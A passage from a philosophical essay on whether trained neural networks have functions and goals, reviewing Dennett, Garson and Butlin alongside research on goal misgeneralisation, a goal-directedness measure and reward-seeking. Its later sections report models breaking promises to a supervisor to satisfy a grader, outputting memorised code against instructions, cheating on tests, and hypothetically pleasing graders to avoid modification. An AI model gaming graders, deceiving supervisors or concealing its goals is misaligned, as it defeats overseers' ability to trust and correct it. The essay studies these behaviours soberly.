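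The intentional stance saves little effort with a thermostat, but a great deal with a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict the computer's next move from its circuits or program, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and working out the best move. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. But he thought the strategy was more useful for some things than for others. Assuming that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, doesn't improve our predictions, because we already expected it to stay there.

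This makes goals sound like perspectival functions, which depend on a description that somebody has chosen. Nagel had earlier treated it as an open question whether the same system might count as goal-directed from one perspective and not from another. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and changed their minds as physics improved. Nagel's independence condition also depends on what people know, because it requires that no *known* law of nature connect the variables.

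A realist will reply that the torpedo turns towards the noise whether or not anybody is trying to predict it. Bedau gives three reasons against making goals depend on human interest. On that view, there would be no goal-directed systems without humans. Undiscovered forms of life would have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. And a marble would acquire a goal if somebody cared whether it returned to the bottom of the bowl.

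These are good objections to the view that an observer's interest creates goals, but they mostly don't apply to Dennett's view. An undiscovered animal's behaviour would still be predictable from the intentional stance if anyone tried, and caring about a marble doesn't make it more useful to treat the marble as an agent. Dennett held that whether the stance works is an objective fact, although only someone who adopts it will notice the pattern that makes it work. Perspectival functions are likewise matters of fact once somebody has chosen the perspective.

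We can predict a machine's behaviour correctly by ascribing to it a goal it doesn't have. Suppose a timer switches a heater on and off on a schedule based on a weather forecast, and the forecast turns out to be perfect. For a week, we could predict everything the timer does by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. But if somebody opened a window, the timer would follow its schedule and the room would get cold. Dennett can agree that the timer doesn't have this goal if he requires the predictions to cover what would happen under disturbance as well as what did happen. This requirement is very close to Nagel's condition of persistence, so Dennett and the realist will usually agree on such cases.

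They may still disagree about whether we need to mention goals at all. Desmond and Huneman ask a similar question about organisms, which is whether an explanation that refers to agency or purposes can always be replaced by one that does not, without losing explanatory power. For a thermostat it probably can, since the bending of the strip explains every click. The torpedo is a less clear case. Suppose a navy fires ten torpedoes from different places and they all hit the same ship. A physicist could calculate each track from the sounds, the wiring and the currents in the water, without mentioning a goal. But ten separate calculations would not show what the tracks have in common, which is that each torpedo would also have hit the ship if it had started somewhere else or if the ship had turned.

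## Whether training gives an AI system purposes

An engineer designing a torpedo that steers by sound decides how the sound at each microphone should move the rudder. Nobody makes such decisions about most of the connections in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Developers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure, called training, adjusts the connections until the network does well on it. Natural selection can arguably give a kidney a purpose even though nobody planned the kidney, so perhaps training can give a network one too.

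### How training works

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another. It does this by multiplying and adding, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the training of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, which goes roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the network a picture.
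2. The network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, such as "panda".
3. The program compares these probabilities with the correct label and calculates the loss, a number that is higher the worse the answer.
4. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. The program repeats all this with other pictures.

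The fourth step is gradient descent. In a simple example, a network has a single weight *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it starts at (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing *w* lowers the loss. If the program moves *w* in the direction opposite to the slope, by 0.05 times the slope's size, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. With more steps, *w* approaches 3.

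Language models start with pre-training, in which the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text and the program compares the prediction with what came next. Many then undergo reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an output and receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer. In one common method, reviewers choose between two replies, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its ratings serve as the reward.

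### Weights that stay because of what they do

After some training, AlexNet tends to produce a certain pattern of activity when shown a picture of a panda. Further training tends to preserve the weights that connect this pattern to the label "panda" because they produce the right answer. Butlin concludes that training gives functions to parts of the network, much as natural selection gives functions to hearts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the same argument about language models, claiming that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped to minimise the loss.

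Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain why philosophers want such a history. Smoke goes with fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. Likewise, if the panda pattern merely went with pandas, it would not be a mistake for a badger to set it off, but it is a failure if the pattern's function is to respond to pandas. This is the idea behind teleosemantics, the view that what an inner state represents depends on its function.

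Butlin admits that the analogy between training and natural selection is imperfect. Natural selection changes a population by making some traits more common, whereas training changes a single system by preserving some of its features and modifying others. In Butlin's comparison, a single network therefore corresponds to a whole population of animals.

### One network and no rivals

This difference matters on Garson's generalised selected effects theory, on which a trait's function is whatever it did that made it multiply more, or last longer, than the alternatives in the same population. Things that never reproduce can therefore have functions too. Some neurons outlast others because of what they do, and a baby may keep using a piercing cry because it brings the father more reliably than a quieter one. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau extend selection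 to both neurons and this kind of learning.

Garson requires a population in order to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but their hardness doesn't have a function. He first replied that the rocks don't affect one another's survival. Critics then pointed out that rocks in a tumbler do, since each grinds down the others. He now says that the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because no rock uses up anything the others need.

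A single network in training seems to fail the test, because it has no other network to outlast. Individual weights are not eliminated either, since the program only changes their values.

Different methods within the network for doing the same task are better candidates. Suppose AlexNet could recognise pandas by their faces or by the bamboo behind them. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so either method fades unless corrections for the remaining errors keep strengthening it. If the bamboo already produces the right label, little error remains to be corrected, so the use of faces is barely strengthened. The two methods then compete for the same corrections, somewhat as the mice compete for the pellet, though it is debatable whether corrections are a resource in Garson's sense.

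Reinforcement learning fits his theory better than pre-training does. A training program may have a chatbot write several replies to one question, score them, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, making one reply more likely makes others less likely. The replies are therefore actual rivals, like the baby's cries, and some do better because of their effects. In pre-training, the text supplies the right answer, and the program calculates how to change the weights without trying out the alternatives.

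Some recent mathematics appears to make this contrast unimportant. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that biologists use to describe evolutionary change. For a single trait, leaving out other sources of change, it has the same form as gradient descent:

- change in a population's average trait = variance of the trait × slope of fitness against the trait
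- change in a network's weight = step size × slope of performance against the weight

As the members of a population become more alike, the slope across the population approaches the slope at a single point, which gradient descent uses. A single network is therefore like a population with almost no variation.

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) shows that gradient descent can faithfully simulate the evolution of a group within a large asexual population if it includes random noise of the right size. To a first approximation, the variance of the noise must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any growth in the group's variance. For example, if mutation adds 4 units and the group's variance grows by 1, the noise must have a variance of 3.

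These results don't answer the objection. Ordinary training doesn't include Grimmer's noise, and a simulation of one group doesn't contain the rest of the population. Frank's law is also too general to identify what has a function. He describes it as only a way of dividing change into parts, and the equation behind it also applies to the rising average hardness of the rocks on the beach.

A better reply is that functions don't always require a population. According to Butlin, the philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback, like natural selection, as a source of functions in its own right. Brandon Conley instead uses Millikan's idea that a device with a function can pass functions on to its products. Garson reports that Conley thinks a connection between neurons can get its function from a brain mechanism whose function is to produce such connections. Gradient descent is also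 a device with a function, since people invented it to produce networks that do well on a chosen measure. The parts of a network could therefore get functions from it without having been selected over alternatives.

This seems to be the strongest case for attributing functions to pre-trained networks. But on this account, the functions depend partly on what people use gradient descent for, so they depend more on human purposes than a kidney's function does.

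### Four candidates for the purpose

If a trained network has a purpose, it could be a low loss, a high reward, whatever the developers intended, or whatever a user wants done. Usually nobody calculates a loss or a reward once the network is in use, so the first two are better described as producing likely text, which the loss measures, and producing replies that reviewers like, which the reward measures.

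*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people hear about it. A language model trained before the move still gives Warsaw as the capital. This answer is a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but a failure if its task is to answer correctly.

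We can extend the example to all four purposes. Suppose the reviewers haven't heard about the move and like compliments. The developers want the model to tell the truth. The user is filling in the answer sheet for a quiz printed before the move, and a program copies the model's whole reply onto the sheet. Finally, suppose that in the training text the question "What is the capital of Poland?" is usually followed by either "Warsaw" or another quiz question. The table shows which replies would succeed:

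| Purpose | "Warsaw" | "Great question! It's Warsaw." | "Kraków" | Another quiz question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely text (low loss) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Replies that reviewers like (high reward) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True answers (the developers' intention) | No | No | Yes | No |
| The printed answer (the user's task) | Yes | No | No | No |

Each purpose also gives the same network a different functional hierarchy. Suppose one part of the network finds the city that goes with a country, and another adds compliments:

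- Relative to likely text, the first part helps to predict the usual next word. The second makes the prediction worse.
- Relative to the reviewers' approval, the first part supplies the answer they expect and the second makes them like it more.
- Relative to true answers, the first part is there to supply facts, and it fails when Poland moves its capital. The second contributes nothing.
- Relative to the user's task, the first part supplies the word for the answer sheet and the second spoils the sheet.

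The 2025 paper uses a model's training history to decide between such purposes. Pre-training doesn't penalise a likely continuation for being false, so the task of a model with only pre-training is to predict text. Reviewers, however, may prefer replies because they are true, and the paper concludes that a model trained on their preferences can acquire the task of answering truthfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider such models especially likely to have inner states that are about the world.

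Reviewers can reward only what they believe to be true. The paper compares the model to a frog that snaps at small black things. Frogs kept this habit because the things were usually food, and a frog that swallowed something else got no nourishment from it. But a false reply that convinces the reviewers gets the same reward as a true one. The model's training history therefore fits "say what reviewers will accept" at least as well as "tell the truth". Winning's example of mice that evolved to hear hawks raises the same problem of how to describe what selection favoured.

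Appealing to the developers' intention avoids this problem. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a language model's proper function is to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries, because its designers intended it to. A false answer is then a failure even if every reviewer liked it. The developers don't need to know about the part that finds cities, any more than a server's owner needs to know about its fan.

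*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats maximising reward, serving users and accomplishing tasks as ends imposed from outside, like a bed's end of being slept on. An oak's growth, by contrast, comes from within. This reasonably describes who chose the ends. But rewards change a network's weights, whereas a bed's frame doesn't change in response to how well people sleep. The reward therefore helps explain why the network has the parts it has.

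As with other artefacts, we can use different purposes to answer different questions. The training measure is most useful for explaining why a part of the network is there. The developers' intention matters more when a customer complains that the product is defective. A user deciding whether to rely on the model for a particular job should consider the purpose of that job.

### Purposes and goals

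A network need not pursue any of these purposes as a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what training or design optimises it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal, because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

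Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. The program that trains AlexNet is an optimiser because it searches for better weights, but the trained network only labels pictures. They suggest that training could also produce a network that does its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below". Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the measure used in training is the base objective.

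In one thought experiment, a network learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so a network that heads for anything red does as well as one that heads for doors. If the network later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go to the red objects instead of the doors. Researchers have since run experiments on the goals that networks learn.

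The maze shows the difference between a part's function, a system's purpose and a system's goal:

- A part of the network has the function of detecting red, because this helped the network to reach doors.
- The purpose of the whole network is to reach doors, if we take the purpose from the base objective.
- The network's goal is to reach red things, if it represents them as its target and plans routes to them.

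In the maze with blue doors, the red detector may work perfectly and the network may reach its goal, but the network doesn't fulfil its purpose. The developers may also have wanted something other than the base objective, such as a network that finds the exit. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this gap between the developers' intention and the base objective from the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

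Their definition of a goal is stricter than the one that fits a homing torpedo, which neither represents a target nor compares plans. Butlin's definition instead requires a certain kind of learning. AlexNet's parts have functions, but by this definition AlexNet has no goals, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions usually affect the situation it faces next, and the system can learn to use this.

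Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method in which the system estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After an action, the training program adjusts the estimate by some fraction of

*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(now) is the current estimate for the action, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards, and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move in a game earns nothing but leads to a position worth an estimated 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for the move was 0, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises, and the system becomes more likely to make the move, which is valuable only for what it leads to. Butlin holds that this sort of learning gives the system as a whole a goal.

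A language model with only pre-training has no goals in this sense, because its predictions during training didn't affect the text it saw next. Reinforcement learning on whole replies comes closer to meeting Butlin's condition, since each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In the abstract of his forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI*, listed on PhilPeople, Butlin says that many AI systems arguably pursue goals such as winning games or helping users. Shea (2026) says in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose.

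Even if a chatbot has goals, we can't identify them just by knowing what its developers or users want. *How to Count AIs* (2026) holds that an AI agent's goals are generalisations from its training data, two kinds of reward training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. On this view, the agent's goals are not a copy of the user's.

### A twin that nobody trained

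The accidental duplicate of a person has a machine counterpart. Suppose a random number generator sets the weights of a new network and, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, they all match those of a trained chatbot. The new network would behave exactly like the chatbot, but none of its parts would be there because of anything they did.

An ordinary copy of the chatbot, like the twin, was not trained separately, but it has its weights because the original's weights did well in training. On Millikan's theory, the copy's parts inherit functions from the original's parts, whereas the twin's parts have none.

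The part that finds cities has the same perspectival function in both networks. It has no teleological function in the twin until the twin serves some purpose, such as answering somebody's geography questions. Before then, if the twin gives Prague as the capital of Poland, its answer is false but the twin isn't malfunctioning.

An engineer who generates many random networks, tests them and keeps only the twin is selecting among networks. This method is impractically slow, but if the networks compete for disk space, it would probably meet Garson's requirement of a population more easily than gradient descent does.

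Whether the twin has goals depends on what we mean by a goal. For Hubinger and colleagues, a network's mesa-objective depends entirely on its internal workings, so the twin has the same one as the chatbot, if the chatbot has one at all. Butlin requires a history of learning, and accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance would not at first be an agent. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, his later criterion excludes one-off lucky changes.

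Butlin reaches a similar verdict about a more realistic case. Somebody could record what a game-playing system does in each situation and train a second network to imitate it, by giving it the right move each time. In Butlin's view, the imitator isn't an agent even if it plays identically, because its training took no account of where each move would lead. He can still allow that the imitator and the twin behave in a goal-directed way, because he says he is not defining goal-directed behaviour.

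The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* contrasts a historical sense of "optimised" with a structural one. If drifting gas happened to form the symbols "1+1=2", we could say that nothing had optimised it in the historical sense, but not in the structural sense. Both senses are useful in discussing the twin. We need only its structure to predict what it will say next. To explain why the chatbot says so many true things, we would cite its training, but for the twin we can cite only luck.

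*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that theories based solely on evolutionary history will struggle to explain what artificial systems represent, and that the relevant functions need not come only from biological evolution. Counting training as a source of functions helps explain how the chatbot could have them, but not how the twin could, since the twin neither evolved nor was trained.

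### A model with a new job

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further, to flag abusive messages. During pre-training, one part of the network had come to detect insults because this helped to predict the next word. The same part now helps to determine which messages the model flags.

Whether the insult detector has a new function depends partly on how the developers fine-tuned the model. If training could have changed the detector but left it alone because it helped, the detector has a new history of being kept for what it does. But developers often freeze the original weights and train only a few added ones, in which case the detector stayed the same because training couldn't change it. On a strictly historical theory, it might then keep only its old function, unless the developers chose this model because it was good at detecting insults. On Wimsatt's formula, the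 new purpose gives the detector a new function whether or not its weights were frozen.

Fine-tuning can also make a useful part harmful. Suppose another part makes the model more likely to answer one insult with another, as people often do online. The part helped the model predict text, but it becomes a hindrance if the developers fine-tune the model to be a polite assistant. Garson accepts that different selection processes can give one thing conflicting functions. In his example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue things like food and sex, and then acquired through learning the function of pursuing cocaine instead.

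If the assistant insults a customer, the part of the model that produced the insult may therefore be doing what pre-training kept it for, though the developers would still have good reason to remove it.

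## Testing which goal an AI system pursues

Hubinger and colleagues described a thought experiment in which a network heads for red things instead of doors. Two years later, other researchers trained real networks that fail in a similar way.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

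This is called goal misgeneralisation: in unfamiliar conditions, a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. The network still avoided enemies and obstacles, so the parts responsible for this were working properly. If we take its purpose from the reward, that purpose was to get the coin, but its behaviour was directed at the end of the level. Wright's plankton show the same mismatch between purpose and behaviour when they are under a lamp.

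Suppose one network seeks coins and another seeks the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels they do the same thing and both get 10 points every time. The training program responds only to reward, so it does not favour the first network, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play a million such levels. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce whichever goal is easier to learn, and running right seems easier than looking for a coin.

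A small change in the training levels can separate the two goals. Suppose each coin gives a reward of 10, 2 percent of the levels have the coin in a random place, and a network that always runs right bumps into it in half of those. Its average reward is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, slightly but consistently less than the 10 earned by a network that seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

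Counting coins is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because the agent can collect them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels when it was moved. A baseline agent got it almost as often, in 55.50 percent. The difference may be due only to the first agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The right goal is less clear in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so only the developers' intention could make the gem the wrong choice.

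The researchers also built a maze with keys and chests. The network was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. In a functional hierarchy, collecting keys is a means to opening chests, but the network's behaviour had become directed at collecting keys.

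### A measure of goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues could design these tests because they had a good idea of which other goal the network might have learned. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how well any suggested goal fits a system's behaviour. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system insofar as this helps us predict what it will do.

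Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. We suppose that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, and we predict what it will do. Because a mouse may pursue cheese without being very good at it, the prediction includes a number β for how reliably it chooses the better option. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to

*e*^(β × value of the action)

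If β is 0, the prediction is that the mouse moves at random. The higher β is, the more often we expect it to go towards the cheese. The researchers choose the β that gives the most accurate predictions, and compare those predictions with pure guessing. For one decision between *n* options, the measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

*MEG* = average of log(predicted probability of what the system did) − log(1/*n*)

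If there are several decisions, one adds up their results. "Maximum entropy" means the prediction assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does at getting cheese.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because it gives the two actions weights of 2 and ½, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

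We can use the same calculation to show why the coin had to move. Imagine a simplified level in which a network chooses once between left and right, and always goes right:

| Suggested goal | Coin always on the right | Coin on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reaching the right-hand end | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the training levels, both goals predict the network's behaviour perfectly. Once the coin can be on either side, "getting the coin" predicts the behaviour no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure applies only to conditions in which someone has observed the system, and suggest that changing those conditions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

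Their measure also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid world, they extended the target from one square to as many as four, and the best possible behaviour then scored lower relative to that target. If many ways of behaving would reach the target, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the measure shows only that its behaviour depends on the cheese. Likewise, the torpedo with crossed wires would score as high for the goal of reaching noise as a correctly wired one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance could fix this.

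Means and ends are harder to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an end only through a certain means, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. This makes it hard to find the top of a functional hierarchy by watching behaviour, because the means may look like an end in itself.

Some choices of goal make the measure useless. Anything that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score if the goal being tested is to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A high score is also not a sign of consciousness, since a thermostat that always switched the heating on and off correctly would get the highest possible score for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

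### Language models with a given goal

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to take ability into account by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a goal.

Suppose a model looks up prices correctly 90 percent of the time when that is the whole task, and compares two given prices correctly 90 percent of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, it should succeed in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of tasks that need one lookup and one comparison. If it succeeds in only 50 percent, lack of ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require combining capabilities, and found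 that most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

The shortfall could have other causes, such as the model losing track of the first result while doing the second step. Researchers could test keeping track as a separate ability, but then the score would depend on which abilities they thought to test. The study also measures only how fully the model pursues a goal that somebody has given it, not whether it has any other goals.

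*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent's basic abilities, then altered its environment in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent coped well with these changes, and also coped with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. These are signs of what Nagel called plasticity. However, objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected the agent's behaviour, much as a decoy affects a torpedo.

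### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a language model's answers. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As with the coin and the end of the level, the two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and its behaviour depends on what it "believes" the grader rewards. To change these beliefs, they trained models further on thousands of invented documents describing what the grader rewards, such as news articles and company memos.

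They could not simply teach a model that the grader likes, say, double quotation marks in computer code. A model that began using them might be inferring that users like them too. They therefore made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that likes double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones, and the documents for the other reversed these preferences. The measure is

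*grader gap* = (rate of double quotes when the grader likes them) − (rate when the users like them)

If the first copy used double quotes in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a model that already uses double quotes 98 percent of the time can hardly use them more often.

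The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap between the grader and any other authority grew during training. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

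In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
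|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke fewer promises than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, so it had not simply become more dishonest. In both columns, it usually did what the grader was described as rewarding. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

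To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, then tried to identify which was which. The method identified all three correctly on short programming tasks. On the three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because the model had favoured the grader to begin with. This is plausible, but it means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence that a model aims to please the grader.

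A comparison with models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests gives better support. That training raised the average grader gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning may not automatically produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and reported that the effect did not appear. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this does not refute the original result.

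The test shows which of two goals the behaviour follows, but not whether the model pursues that goal as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include in their definition a model that pleases the grader only to avoid being modified. Such a model could give the rewarded answer in training while keeping a different goal, and the rewards would do nothing to remove that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously.

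### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model that divides a system's attempts at a task into those that seek reward and those that do not. The result resembles an equation that biologists use for competing types in a population. In its simplest form, if *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, then

rate of change of *p* ∝ *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with reward-seeking − average reward without it)

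When *p* is 0.01, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01, and when *p* is 0.5, it is 0.25. With the same advantage in reward, the share therefore grows about 25 times faster when half the attempts seek reward than when 1% do. If the two kinds of attempt earn the same reward, the share does not change, as happens when the coin is at the end of every level.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training set-ups. Højmark and colleagues suggest one such pressure: they expect further training to make models follow the grader more, because this strategy works in many different tasks. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training. If all of them are at one game, a trick that works only in that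 game can be rewarded 10,000 times. If they are spread equally across 100 games, each such trick can be rewarded only 100 times, but guessing what the grader wants may help in all 10,000 attempts.

In CoinRun, varied levels trained the network to seek the coin because running right no longer earned the full reward, but a model that follows the grader would not be discouraged by varied tasks, since that strategy works in every task with a grader. To discourage it, training would need tasks where guessing what the grader will reward leads to a lower score.

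A trait can spread because it earns reward without the system having reward as its goal. On the etiological account, earning reward could be one of the trait's functions. Avoiding lava in CoinRun is such a trait, and a network can do it without representing rewards or graders.

Some traits may also spread during training without themselves increasing reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. They measured the features at the twelfth layer and trained only later layers, so that the same text always produced the same features. Any change in how common a feature was therefore had to come from a change in the texts the model wrote. The Price equation, which Frank had applied to learning in general, predicted these changes accurately, and a feature's initial correlation with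 reward helped predict whether it would become more or less common.

A feature can correlate with reward without having a function. If correct answers happen to be more formal, a feature that responds to formal language may become more common even though formality never helped to solve a problem. The feature would then be like the thump of the heart, which natural selection preserved along with pumping.

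### Other explanations of goal-like behaviour

A language model that seems to pursue a goal may be repeating familiar text. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the company Irregular hid security flaws in publicly available code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, so the apparent search for flaws was partly a comparison with that code.

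In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to output memorised code. The model repeatedly output it anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as breaking the rules to get the expected answer, but a strong habit of completing familiar text might produce the same behaviour. Giving the model tasks in which the remembered code leads to a wrong answer could help distinguish the two explanations. Whatever the cause, how well the model did depends on whether it is judged by correct answers or by following instructions.

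Højmark and colleagues tried to rule out imitation by using documents that described what graders and other authorities like but gave the models no examples of AI models acting on those preferences.

Role-play is harder to rule out. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on questions mostly about itself and let it choose its own rewards. He ran the training 60 times from the same starting point, with the same questions in the same order. One resulting model claimed feelings in a human-like way, another spoke as a loyal Party member, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always denied being conscious, but afterwards many versions said they were. Many of those versions also answered "yes" to any question.

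A model's statements about its goals or feelings are therefore poor evidence of either. Behavioural tests are better evidence about goals, but none measures consciousness. Moving a coin or changing a model's beliefs about its grader can show what its behaviour depends on, and the result would be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

A model that plays the same role persistently enough may also be pursuing a goal in the behavioural sense. For example, a model might play an ambitious student whenever there is a grader. While the role lasts, it might find new ways to please the grader when the old ones fail, just as a torpedo turns when its target ship turns. If a single sentence in the prompt could replace the student with a character who did not care about marks, that would show that the goal depended on the role.

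A third possibility is that a model has learned a narrow habit, such as always adding a line that skips a difficult test, without representing what the grader rewards. Redwood Research gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is nearby. Training would strengthen this circuit if grabbing trash earned a reward. Redwood distinguishes such patterns from motivations, which favour actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. It adds that even a motivation need not be a coherent long-term goal.

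The cheating learned by "Hacker Opus" falls somewhere between a habit and a general goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers at Anthropic trained this version of their Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It went on to cheat in other graded tasks, so it had learned more than a few task-specific tricks. But it refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not in others.

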